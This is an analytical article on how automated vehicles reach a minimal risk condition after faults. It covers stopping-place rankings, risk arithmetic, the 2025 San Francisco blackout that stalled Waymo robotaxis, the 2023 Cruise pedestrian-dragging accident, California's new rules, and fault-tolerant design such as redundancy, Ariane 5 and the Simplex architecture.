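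The regulation requires the car to reach a minimal risk condition in certain circumstances but does not fix how it gets there or where it ends up, according to a proposal for the accompanying guidance summarized on GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Under the proposed guidance, the car should come to a full stop with the parking brake on. Examples of an acceptable end state range from stopping in the lane to leaving the motorway or driving to the nearest parking space.

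Manufacturers must report cases in which a car needed to reach a minimal risk condition and failed. But SAE's *ADS* (2026), a submission to the drafting group, points out that they need not report a car that reached the condition in an unsafe place, because the regulation does not define an unsafe place. Regulators could therefore see few reported failures even if cars regularly stopped in unsafe places. Another SAE submission, *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), proposes guidance under which every system that leaves its operational design domain must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules, though it would not have to succeed.

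*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) also changed the European Union's approval rules by amending the European Commission's 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles.

For now, the manufacturer mostly decides what counts as minimal. It chooses which stopping places the software considers and how the software weighs them, and it defends these choices to the authority that approves the vehicle.

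### Ranking the places to stop

Years before his post, Smith had proposed a ranking of possible conditions. It runs from stopping on the spot, through stopping in an active traffic lane, on a narrow shoulder, on a wide shoulder and in a car park, to stopping at the entrance of a hospital emergency department. The hospital makes sense when a passenger is ill. Under J3016, only crash risk counts, so a hospital entrance would be no better than any other parking place. BSI's "collision or other loss" could also cover harm to the passenger's health.

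BSI has since developed its own ranking of stopping places, which García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues summarise in *Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles* (2026). From least to most risky, the places are designated parking areas, lay-bys, hard shoulders, soft shoulders, side roads, bus or cycle lanes, and traffic lanes that the stopped car blocks. Weather, traffic, road geometry, passengers and cargo can change the risk of a particular place.

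The safest place to stop may be the most dangerous to reach, so BSI's *Minimal risk events (MRX) for automated vehicles* (2025), a guide for industry, ranks both manoeuvres and stopping places to find the combination with the lowest overall risk. The choice also depends on the event that triggered the manoeuvre. For example, a car with failing sensors may be unable to detect a route to a lay-by that a car with only a flat tyre could detect.

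Road builders can also shorten the drive to a good stopping place. García and colleagues propose two kinds:

- An *emergency refuge lane* is a row of parking slots beside the hard shoulder, so that the shoulder itself stays free. A car slows down along the shoulder to 30 km/h or less and pulls into a free slot.
- A *safe harbour* is a car park inside a motorway junction, behind a barrier. It is the safest option, but a damaged car may not get that far.

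The researchers measured how long a slot must be by having three drivers pull in ahead of a parked car, ten times at each of three speeds. The space needed, including the car, grew from about 10 m at 10 km/h to almost 13 m at 30 km/h. They recommend slots at least 13 m long, a width of 3 m, and a taper of at least 8 m at each end. A lane for five cars would be 5 × 13 + 2 × 8 = 81 m long, plus space for a tow truck. A safe harbour can hold more, depending on the junction. With the tightest ramps they considered, it has room for 12 cars if the exit and entrance ramps are 125 m apart and 100 cars if they are 250 m apart.

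The drivers could see and their cars worked properly, so 13 m is a minimum. García and colleagues say that vehicles with extensive sensor failures may need more, and that nobody has yet tried the designs with real automated traffic. They don't estimate how many refuge lanes a road needs, because that depends on how many automated cars use the road and how often those cars fail.

### Stop now, or drive 400 metres?

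Suppose an automated car on a motorway loses some of its sensors while in the lane next to the edge. The nearest usable shoulder begins 400 m ahead. The car can stop in its lane now or drive slowly to the shoulder.

Crashes into stationary vehicles are common enough to matter. One American estimate for 2016 to 2018 attributed roughly 570 deaths and 14,000 injuries a year to crashes involving disabled vehicles. A British government review in 2020 found that collisions between moving and stopped vehicles were more likely on motorways that use the former hard shoulder as a traffic lane. Such figures show that the danger is real, but they don't give the chance that a passing driver hits a stopped car, since a count of crashes leaves out everyone who drove past safely. The numbers below are therefore assumptions:

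- 1,000 vehicles an hour use the lane, and one driver in 10,000 fails to avoid a stationary or crawling car, as in the earlier example of a car stopped on a motorway.
- One passing driver in 200,000 hits a car parked on the shoulder.
- Help takes half an hour to reach the car in either place.
- The car covers the 400 m at 10 m/s, which takes 40 seconds.
- All collisions are equally bad.

If the car stops in its lane, 500 vehicles come up behind it before help arrives, and the risk of a collision is about 500/10,000 = 5%. If it drives on to the shoulder, about 11 vehicles come up behind it on the way, which adds 0.11%, and 500 pass it once it has stopped there, which adds 0.25%. Driving is therefore the better choice if the chance that the damaged sensors cause a collision on the way is less than about 5 − 0.36 = 4.6%.

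In general, the car should drive on if

r < qTp − qtp − qT′p′

where

- r is the chance that the degraded sensors cause a collision on the way,
- q is the number of vehicles per hour,
- T is how long the car would stand in the lane, t how long the drive takes and T′ how long the car would stand on the shoulder,
- p is the chance that a driver fails to avoid the car in the lane, and p′ the chance that a passing driver hits it on the shoulder.

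| Situation | Risk of stopping in the lane | Risk of driving on, without sensor errors | Largest acceptable r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 vehicles an hour, help after 30 minutes | 5% | 0.36% | 4.6% |
| The same, but the road operator closes the lane after 3 minutes | 0.5% | 0.36% | 0.14% |
| 50 vehicles an hour at night, help after 30 minutes | 0.25% | 0.02% | 0.23% |

A limit of 4.6% is very generous. Human drivers have a police-reported crash roughly once in several hundred thousand kilometres, so their risk over an ordinary 400 m is about one in a million. The damaged car could be tens of thousands of times more likely to crash than a human driver and still do better by driving on. The case for driving on is stronger still because a car that hits a stationary one at 30 m/s has nine times the kinetic energy of the damaged car at 10 m/s.

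Stopping in the lane may be better if the car would otherwise have to cross another lane that it can't see. With 1,000 vehicles an hour in that lane, one passes every 3.6 seconds on average. If they arrive at random and the car needs a gap of 1.5 seconds, the chance that a vehicle is in the way is about 34%. If more than about one in seven of those drivers fails to avoid the car, r exceeds 4.6% and stopping in the lane is better. The system in Smith's example of the deer can't see sideways, so it may be right to stop where it is. Smith would still count the stop as a failure of the driving system, because the manufacturer could have avoided the choice by fitting a spare sensor.

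Once the car is on the shoulder, driving further is much harder to justify. Suppose the car could drive along the shoulder at 30 km/h to a refuge lane 2 km ahead, where it would be perfectly safe. The trip would avoid the 0.25% risk of waiting on the shoulder but add a risk of about 0.03% from passing traffic. It is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of a collision caused by the sensors is less than about 0.22% over the 2 km. Per metre, that limit is roughly 100 times stricter than the one for leaving the traffic lane. A car with a flat tyre and good sensors might meet it easily, but for a car with poor sensors the shoulder may already be the best place to stop.

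## What has happened when driverless cars stopped where they were?

The calculation for the car on the motorway assumed that only one car is in trouble and that help reaches it within half an hour. Robotaxis, which carry paying passengers without a driver, have tested both assumptions on public roads.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had hundreds of robotaxis in the city.

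Drivers in California must treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where everybody stops and then goes in order of arrival. Waymo's cars follow the same rule, but sometimes a car first requests confirmation from one of the company's remote assistants. The assistant doesn't drive the car. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the assistant signals the safest action and the car then typically goes ahead. Waymo introduced these checks in its early days "out of an abundance of caution", according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

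Until an answer comes, the car stands still. That usually takes little time, Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, the state body that licenses robotaxi services. The city replied in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), and the two filings together show how the day went:

- **Noon.** The first traffic lights go dark, and the cars cope well for several hours.
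- **2:20 p.m.** Firefighters reach the burning substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic. They have to move it to make room for other crews.
- **3 p.m.** Waymo begins to call cars back because its own depots have lost power.
- **5 p.m.** Requests for confirmation rise far above their normal level.
- **5:14 p.m.** An ambulance sets out for an address near 7th Street. A stationary Waymo car blocks its way, and it arrives 40 minutes late.
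- **5:43 p.m.** A dispatcher phones Waymo because one of its cars is blocking a crew on the way to another fire. Ten minutes later the dispatcher is still on hold.
- **5:55 p.m.** Waymo suspends its service.

Most reports of trouble reached the city between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension ended new bookings but did not clear the cars already on the road. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's Sam Cooper told a city hearing on 2 March 2026 that the company had not suspended service sooner because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations. It had also relied on the power company's overly optimistic forecasts of when the electricity would return.

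Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times that day and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company himself.

### Why the requests piled up

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants for a fleet of about 3,000 cars across the United States, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). A small team can serve many cars if few of them need help at once.

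Suppose 20 assistants are on duty and each request takes a minute, so together they can answer 1,200 an hour. If 1,000 requests arrive in an hour, cars typically wait only seconds for an answer. If requests rise by 80%, to 1,800, then 600 are still unanswered at the end of the hour, and a car that sends a request then waits half an hour.

Cars queuing for help can also lengthen the queue by causing other cars to ask for help. A car that waits at a junction slows the traffic around it, and Waymo lists congestion and erratic driving by others among the causes of that day's stops.

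The cars were in effect following the rule "do not enter the junction until somebody confirms it is safe". This is a safety property, and a car that waits for ever satisfies it. Waymo's description gives no limit on the wait. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the breakdown was a failure of operational management, not of software. That is fair if the plan was always for people to answer quickly, since the cars did what Waymo designed them to do. But Waymo also chose a design in which a shortage of assistants leaves cars standing in the road.

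### What the figures count

| Figure | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 829 | Waymo | Cars that drove in the blackout area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. |
| 1,593 | Waymo | Stops of two minutes or more in that area during those hours |
| More than 7,000 | Waymo | Dark traffic lights that its cars crossed that Saturday |
| 62 and 2 | Waymo | Cars that its own staff or tow trucks retrieved, and cars that emergency crews moved |
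| 42 | SFMTA | Separate incidents with driverless cars reported to the city between 2 p.m. and midnight |

Waymo at first refused to disclose the number of stops, claiming it was a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It published the figure three weeks later. KQED and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority have since described the event as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which confuses stops with cars. There were 829 cars in the area, so each stopped about twice on average.

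Not all of the 1,593 stops happened at dark traffic lights. Waymo says that some were ordinary delays, such as waiting behind another stopped vehicle. The official definition covers only stops in which the car cannot proceed without outside help, but the company argues that nobody can be sure a stop meets that definition without reviewing it. However, the count does not show how long the stops lasted. At two minutes each, they add up to 53 hours, which is the minimum.

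More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The rest number at most 64, which matches the 62 retrievals plus the two cars that emergency crews moved. San Francisco's own records contain at least four incidents in which emergency crews moved a car, and the city believes its staff were too busy to record many others.

Even if every stop had happened at a dark traffic light, about three-quarters of the 7,000 crossings would have had no two-minute delay. That is good evidence that the cars can handle dark lights, but weaker evidence about the effect on the city, because one stopped car can block a junction for everyone behind it.

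San Francisco acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of the robotaxis from that of the blackout. Emergency calls rose by about 40% that day, and the large majority had nothing to do with driverless cars. But there were 42 reported incidents with driverless cars, compared with six the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was 41 minutes late.

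### One rule for a whole fleet

Cars in a fleet run the same software and depend on the same assistants, so whatever stops one car is likely to stop others at the same moment. Human drivers also hesitate at a dark junction, but some wait a second and others ten, and an impatient one eventually goes.

Suppose each of 800 cars needs help 1% of the time. If the cars need help independently, about 8 need it at any moment, and more than 20 need it only about 0.01% of the time, so a team of 20 would almost always be enough. Suppose instead that a shared cause makes all 800 need help together, again 1% of the time. Each car is stuck just as often as before, so a company that measures reliability car by car would see no difference. But no team of reasonable size could answer 800 requests at once.

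Driverless cars had also stopped in groups before the December blackout. Fortune (2023) reproduced a 2022 social media post in which a user reported that six cars from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, had stopped at one San Francisco junction for 20 minutes, two of them on the wrong side of the road. In August 2023, one day after the commission allowed Cruise to expand its service, about ten of its cars stopped together in the narrow streets of the North Beach district. Cruise blamed a large festival for overloading the mobile network that connected the cars to its staff.

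A driverless car that pulls over can still obstruct traffic. During a storm in Austin, Texas, in 2024, several driverless cars left the flow of traffic as a precaution, but some stopped where they partly blocked the road, including on a ramp. Like the power plants that disconnected in Spain and Portugal, each car followed a protective rule that made sense for it individually.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a district as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. These changes should help in the next blackout, but not if its cause, such as a major earthquake, also cuts the connection to the cars.

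### A car that should have stayed where it was

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco made things worse by moving instead of staying still. The following account comes from Cruise's recall report to the federal road safety agency and from an investigation that a law firm and the engineering company Exponent did for Cruise.

A human driver hit a woman crossing a street, throwing her into the path of the Cruise car. The car braked hard but still hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to pull out of traffic after such an impact, so it drove on towards the kerb, dragging the woman underneath it for about 6 m and reaching about 12 km/h. It stopped again only because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a mechanical fault. The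 woman survived with serious injuries.

Pulling over is a minimal risk manoeuvre, and most rankings of stopping places put the kerb above a traffic lane. It would have been reasonable after a light bump from the side. But the car's model of its surroundings no longer included the woman, although one of its cameras had her legs in view. The outcomes the software evaluated did not include dragging anybody. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

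Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that a car stays stopped after more types of collision. Cruise estimated that without the change, a similar serious injury might happen once every 16 to 160 million km. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed the company had not been open about the dragging. General Motors gave up the robotaxi business in December 2024.

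The accident shows that a car needs good information about its surroundings before it moves off from a standstill, and a collision is one of the events most likely to have spoilt that information. Staying put is not always right either, since a car left in a fast lane may be hit again. *Automated vehicles* (2026) maps what can happen once a car has reached a minimal risk condition. In many of its scenarios the car has to move again for a while, sometimes with a partly broken driving system. The remote operator may then have to choose between staying and moving when the risks of both are unacceptable.

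### Sorting the incidents

Researchers have begun to collect such cases. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, drew on news reports, a legislative hearing, a court case and documents from San Francisco. They list eleven entries and assign each to one or more parts of a driving system:

- **Perception** detects and recognises what is around the car. An example is a car that drove through an emergency scene and into fallen power lines.
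- **Planning** chooses what to do. The Austin cars that pulled over in bad places belong here.
- **Control** carries out the movement. The researchers put the ten cars in North Beach in this class.

Seven entries involve control, six involve planning and five involve perception. The paper argues that current systems lack ways to understand people with authority over the road, such as a police officer waving traffic through. It recommends cars that recognise gestures and spoken instructions, and better remote guidance for those that get stuck. In March 2026, a driverless car in Austin obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. A car that could follow a paramedic's instructions might have cleared the road in seconds.

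The collection shows which kinds of failure occur but not how often. It doesn't count the stops that went well or give the distances driven, and five of its eleven entries come from a single report on one hearing. One entry concerns a food delivery robot, not a car. In four entries, including the Cruise accident, the trouble came mainly from the vehicle moving. Tandon and colleagues attribute the harm in what appears to be that accident to the car's sudden stop, but the investigation for Cruise found that the dragging happened when the car set off again.

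The three classes also fit the blackout poorly. The cars could mostly recognise a dark traffic light and had the rule for it, and their brakes and steering worked. But there were too few people to answer the cars' requests for help, and the classification has no category for that failure. More remote guidance, one of the remedies Tandon and colleagues propose, would make the cars more dependent on those people unless companies also plan for moments when every car needs them.

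### Is a blocked road better than a collision?

When a single car is unsure what to do at a junction, waiting is often the right choice. A collision can kill somebody within a second, while a short wait briefly delays the drivers behind. Robotaxi companies can also cite their crash records. Waymo told the March hearing that its cars in San Francisco had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers.

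The company made that comparison itself. Waymo also took part in a 2024 study with the insurer Swiss Re, but that study used insurance claims, which depend less on the company's judgement about what counts as a crash. Over about 41 million km, it found two injury claims, where human drivers would have caused about 26, a difference too large to be luck.

Crash statistics and insurance claims can both miss harm from stalled cars. If a stalled car delays an ambulance, the harm to the patient does not appear in crash statistics. Claims against a car's insurer cover only harm for which the car may be liable, so they have the same gap as the blame rules for collisions.

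As a rough calculation, suppose human drivers have one crash with serious injuries every 7 million km, and a fleet of robotaxis drives 70 million km a year. Human drivers would have ten such crashes over that distance, and the fleet, with 88% fewer, would have about one. Stalled cars would have to contribute to about nine equally serious outcomes a year, recorded or not, to cancel that benefit. San Francisco's records of the blackout include one ambulance that came 40 minutes late, but not what happened to the patient. On this evidence, robotaxis probably still prevent more serious harm than their stops cause.

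But that calculation compares robotaxis with human drivers, while a company deciding how long its cars should wait at a dark junction is comparing two versions of the same robotaxi. The crash record comes from millions of kilometres of ordinary driving, in which cars rarely wait for an assistant, so robotaxis would probably keep most of the benefit if the wait were limited. *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a similar point from Koopman's interview with the magazine Fast Company, that the benefits may be larger but people still have to acknowledge the burdens. Fast Company found that calls from the city's traffic centre to Waymo about stuck cars have averaged about 20 minutes since 2024, so the delays were not confined to one bad evening.

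Making driverless cars less cautious is also risky. In late May 2026, Waymo suspended its freeway service in the San Francisco area and three other places to review how its cars handle construction zones. According to SFist (2026), a passenger had reported that a car drove through an active work zone. In that case, stopping too early would have been a less serious mistake.

### New rules for stalled cars

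San Francisco can't regulate robotaxis itself, because California leaves this to state agencies. Much of what the state has done since the Cruise accident is set deadlines. A 2024 law, AB 1777, requires companies to run a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds. It took effect in July 2026, a little over six months after the dispatcher's 53-minute call.

The DMV adopted wider rules in April 2026, summarised in Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*. Local emergency officials can now declare an area off limits, and a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of being notified. The rules also set standards for remote staff and allow the DMV to restrict a company's operations without withdrawing its whole permit. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, by Wilson, Mizerak and colleagues, explains that each company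 must also submit a *safety case*, a documented argument that its system is acceptably safe.

A stationary car can break the two-minute rule by staying where it is, but it could not break the rule for dark junctions that way. At 5:32 p.m. on the day of the blackout, the city sent its first message to avoid the area of the second fire, and a Waymo car was still blocking the street 11 minutes later. Companies now have a legal reason to make sure a car can leave even when no assistant is free.

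From 2028, another law, SB 1246, will require companies to provide stronger operator support and allow local penalties of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The 40-minute ambulance delay would have qualified for a penalty. But when someone's heart stops, the chance of survival falls by roughly 7 to 10% with every minute without treatment, so an obstruction can lead to a death long before the penalty applies.

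The California Public Utilities Commission has moved more slowly. San Francisco asked it to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, joint exercises with the city, and public data on where cars stop and for how long. Two weeks earlier, Waymo had told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the current proceedings needed to address. In August 2026, Waymo announced that the commission had approved its expansion, which should let it offer rides in 18 counties (Engadget, *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*, 2026). The commission's draft *Track 1A Decision* (2026), published the following month, covers permits, exemptions, airports and vehicles built without driver's controls, but not stalled cars. The commission can vote on it on 8 October 2026 at the earliest.

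## How are systems designed to keep working after a fault?

A rule can penalise a company after its car blocks a street, but engineers can build the car so that one broken part does not leave it stuck there. They describe a system's behaviour after a fault as fail-safe, fail-degraded or fail-operational, though for a long time they disagreed about what these terms meant.

### Fail-safe, fail-degraded, fail-operational

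*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2022) cites 22 publications that use terms such as "fail-operational" and "fail-safe" without defining them. The publications that define them contradict each other. In some, a fail-operational system carries on as if nothing had happened. In others, it abandons normal operation and keeps only what it needs to reach a defined state. One definition requires only that a fault never lead to a safety-related situation. "Fail-safe" usually meant switching to a defined state, but the safety researchers Möller and Hansson used it for a system designed not to fail in the first place.

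If a car's main computer fails and a backup steers the car to the hard shoulder, the car is fail-operational under some of these definitions and fail-safe under others. A manufacturer and a supplier could therefore sign the same contract and expect different cars. The main automotive safety standards did not define the terms, and some writers left it unclear whether they meant a whole vehicle or one of its parts.

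Stolte and colleagues define the terms by whether a system has a fault, can stay in a safe state, still performs its specified function, and performs it at least as well as a fault-free system should.

| Term | Safe state | Function | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Kept | Continues at full performance | Steering with two motors, each strong enough to do the job alone |
| Fail-degraded | Kept | Continues at reduced performance | An engine's limp-home mode, which lets the driver finish the trip slowly |
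| Fail-safe | Kept | Stops | An automated car that gives up its trip and brings itself to a safe stop |
| Fail-unsafe | Lost | Irrelevant | Steering whose only motor fails on a bend |

The car that reaches the shoulder on its backup system is fail-safe because it does not complete its trip. The label applies only if stopping on the shoulder is safe, since Stolte and colleagues point out that a minimal risk condition is not necessarily a safe state.

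The correct term for a fault response depends on whether it describes a component or the whole system. Suppose a car needs 100 units of steering torque and has two motors. When one motor breaks, it switches itself off so that it cannot work against the other. If each motor can supply 100 units, the steering is fail-operational for this fault. If each can supply only 60, the steering is fail-degraded, provided that 60 units are enough to drive safely. If they are not, it is fail-unsafe. In the first two cases, the broken motor is fail-safe, although the steering as a whole is fail-operational or fail-degraded.

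Each label also applies only to a particular combination of faults. A system with 20 possible faults has 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, and the common assumption that faults occur one at a time covers only 20 of them. One combination that the design cannot handle makes the claim "this car is fail-operational" false. Stolte and colleagues admit that nobody had yet tried the taxonomy in series production, and that real faults may not divide neatly into separate items.

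### How much does a spare channel help?

A *channel* is a set of parts that can do a job alone, such as a steering motor with its own computer and power supply. Engineers usually assume that a channel fails at a constant rate λ, so its probability of surviving t hours is e^(−λt), the formula given in *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois course slides. With λ = 10⁻⁵ per hour, a channel lasts 100,000 hours on average.

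Two such channels both fail in the following way, if their failures are independent:

1. Either channel fails first. This happens at a rate of 2λ, or 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.
2. The system needs a time T to reach a safe state. The other channel fails during that time with a probability of about λT.
3. The system therefore loses both channels before it is safe at a rate of about 2λ²T.

If the system can reach a safe state in 10 seconds, T is 1/360 of an hour and the rate is about 6 × 10⁻¹³ per hour. If it needs 3 hours, as when a car finishes a long trip instead of stopping, the rate is about 1,000 times higher but still tiny, at 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

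They are also too optimistic, because some events disable both channels at once. Water can get into both connectors, or a bad batch of chips can end up in both computers. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. If 1% of a channel's failures are of this kind, they add 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷ per hour to the rate at which the system loses both channels. The last column of the table assumes a million cars that each drive 400 hours a year.

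| Design | Loss of all channels, per hour | In the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 10⁻⁵ | 4,000 a year |
| Two independent channels, safe state after 3 hours | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | One in about 4 years |
| Two independent channels, safe state after 10 seconds | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | One in about 4,500 years |
| Two channels, 1% of failures in common | About 10⁻⁷ | 40 a year |

If 1% of failures affect both channels at once, adding a second channel makes the system 100 times less likely to fail than one channel alone, however fast the system reaches a safe state. Stopping in 10 seconds instead of 3 hours then reduces the total chance of failure by less than 1%. The 3 hours would matter only if engineers had reduced the share of failures that affect both channels to around 0.006%.

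An undetected failure in a spare is just as harmful. Suppose failures in either channel go undetected until a workshop checks both, every 1,000 hours. Each channel has a 1% chance of failing between checks, so the probability that both fail is 10⁻⁴ per 1,000 hours, or again 10⁻⁷ per hour.

Engineers reduce the share of failures common to all channels by making the channels different. According to the Purdue University lecture slides *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, the Boeing 777's flight controls have three parallel channels, each with three processors from different makers. If a design flaw disables one make of processor, every channel still has two working processors.

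### Ariane 5 Flight 501

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after its main engine ignited. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a backup unit that failed for the same reason as the unit it was meant to replace.

Two inertial reference units measured the rocket's attitude and movement. One was active, and the other ran alongside it so that the main computer could switch to it. They had identical hardware and software, and the software came almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4.

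Part of that software aligned the units before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of an old Ariane 4 requirement, which let the crew restart an interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after ignition, the software tried to convert a number related to this speed to a signed 16-bit integer, but the number was larger than 32,767, the maximum for that format.

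The specification required a unit to report any such error, store the details and shut down its processor. The backup did this first. The active unit hit the same error about 0.05 seconds later, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The main computer read the active unit's last output, a diagnostic pattern, as flight data. It then swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the force of the air broke the rocket apart.

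Shutting down a faulty unit makes sense after a random hardware failure, because the other unit is almost certainly healthy. The board found that the Ariane programme had a culture of planning only for random failures. But two copies of a program with the same inputs make the same mistake, so close to 100% of software design errors were common to both units, and the shutdown rule switched off "two still healthy critical units of equipment". In the terms of Stolte and colleagues, a unit that shuts itself down is fail-safe only while the other one works.

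Protecting against the error would have used a little computing time. The engineers had identified seven variables that could trigger it and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80% and partly because they believed these three had physical limits or large safety margins. Nobody had checked that belief against Ariane 5's planned trajectory.

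The board recommended that no sensor be allowed to stop sending its best estimates. This advice is clearly right in this case, because the failed calculation was useless in flight and the unit could have ignored it. But a bad estimate can also do harm, as the diagnostic pattern did, so a general rule should also require the receiving system to tell measurements from error messages and judge how far to trust the data.

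### A simple controller behind a complex one

Copies of a complex program share its design errors, so another approach is to back it up with a different, much simpler program. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed the best-known version, the *Simplex architecture*, so that engineers could safely change a machine's software while the machine is running (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998, *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*).

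Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, introduces the idea with a program that sorts a list:

1. A fast program that nobody has managed to verify sorts the list. The system lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or change any.
2. A checker reads through the result once to see whether it is in order.
3. If the result is wrong or late, a slow program with a proof of correctness sorts the list instead.

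The final list is always correct, even if the fast program is full of errors, because checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it.

A machine's controller is harder to check, because it may be impossible to tell whether a particular steering command is right. Sha's solution is to check whether the simple controller could still recover from the state the command would lead to. If it could, the system carries out the command. Otherwise, the system rejects the command and the simple controller takes over.

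Suppose the car heading for a wall moves at 20 m/s and its simple controller can only brake at 6 m/s², so it needs 33.3 m to stop. Every 0.1 seconds, the complex controller issues a command, and a monitor calculates the distance that would remain after it. At 36 m from the wall, holding the speed would leave 34 m, so the monitor allows it. At 34 m, holding the speed would leave only 32 m, which is too short to stop, so the simple controller brakes and the car stops 0.7 m from the wall. If the monitor had allowed that command, the car would have hit the wall at 4 m/s. A real monitor would also need a margin for delays and measurement errors, and a larger margin would make it intervene earlier, as with the robots among pedestrians.

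In Simplex, the safe state is a controlled invariant set, a set of states in which the simple controller can keep the machine, so the machine does not have to stop. Sha's main example is again the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's control laws. Pilots and engineers had more than 25 years of experience with those laws. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle, so the safe state after a software fault is continued flight.

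Sha lists three things to verify: that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the monitor, that the simple controller runs on time, and that it works despite every fault the design assumes. The last check covers only those assumed faults. If both controllers had taken their data from Ariane's two inertial units, the simple one would have lacked valid data too.

The complex part can be a person rather than software. Sha mentions a patient who presses a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient, but the pump still has to be safe, so it must limit what the button can do.

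### A way out before every move

In city traffic, the states from which a car can recover change whenever somebody else moves. Pek and Althoff (2021), in *Fail-Safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, therefore calculate a new way out for every new plan:

1. An ordinary planner proposes a trajectory, based on what other road users will most likely do.
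2. A second program calculates every place that the others could legally reach.
3. It finds the *time-to-react*, the last moment on the proposed trajectory at which the car can still escape, whatever the others legally do.
4. From that moment it plans a *fail-safe trajectory*. The car brakes if braking is enough and otherwise swerves into a neighbouring lane. The trajectory must end in a state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely.
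5. If all this succeeds, the car may follow the proposed trajectory up to the time-to-react. If not, it keeps to the last verified plan, including that plan's way out.

The proof is by induction. The car starts at a standstill, which counts as safe, and stays there until it has a verified plan. From then on it either switches to a new verified plan or continues with the old one, so it always has a verified plan to follow. A car that can never verify a first plan never moves, and other safety filters share this weakness.

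This method avoids much of the freezing that worst-case predictions cause, because only the way out and the part of the proposed trajectory before the time-to-react have to be safe. The planner usually has a new plan before the car needs the way out.

Swerving can make the time-to-react later. In the tests, the car could brake at up to 4 m/s² and accelerate sideways at up to 8 m/s², with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds for both. At 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), it needs 13.9²/8 + 0.3 × 13.9 ≈ 28 m to stop before a stationary obstacle. Moving 3.5 m into the next lane takes √(2 × 3.5/8) + 0.3 ≈ 1.2 seconds, during which the car covers 17 m. Below about 7.5 m/s, braking needs less room than swerving.

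Pek and Althoff ran their fail-safe planner on the computer of a BMW test vehicle for 127 drives with foam dummies and simulated traffic, and the car avoided every collision. In one drive, they replaced the ordinary planner with a deliberately bad one that chose random speeds, weaved from side to side and ignored a dummy car in its lane. The BMW switched to its fail-safe trajectory and stopped just in front of the dummy. In another, a foam pedestrian stepped out and the car swerved into the next lane, reaching the strongest sideways acceleration of all the tests, 4.8 m/s².

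They also ran the method on recordings of a person driving 17 km through traffic near Munich. Of four drives, they reported the one with the most interventions. The method verified 6,056 of 6,157 checks and rejected the other 101.

| Reason for rejecting the plan | Checks | Pek and Althoff's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the car in front | 26 | Justified |
| The car's picture of its surroundings was too uncertain | 18 | Justified |
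| A pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | Justified |
| The program did not know who had right of way | 33 | Not justified |
| The program failed to find a way out that existed | 14 | Not justified |
| Another car drove off the edge of the map | 7 | Not justified |

The 18 uncertain cases are debatable, because the car may not have been in danger. If they count as unjustified, the method would have intervened unnecessarily in 72 checks, which is still only 1.2% of the total. The longest unjustified intervention that Pek and Althoff found would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%. But a person was driving, so the car never carried out these interventions, and the recordings can't show how the surrounding traffic would have reacted.

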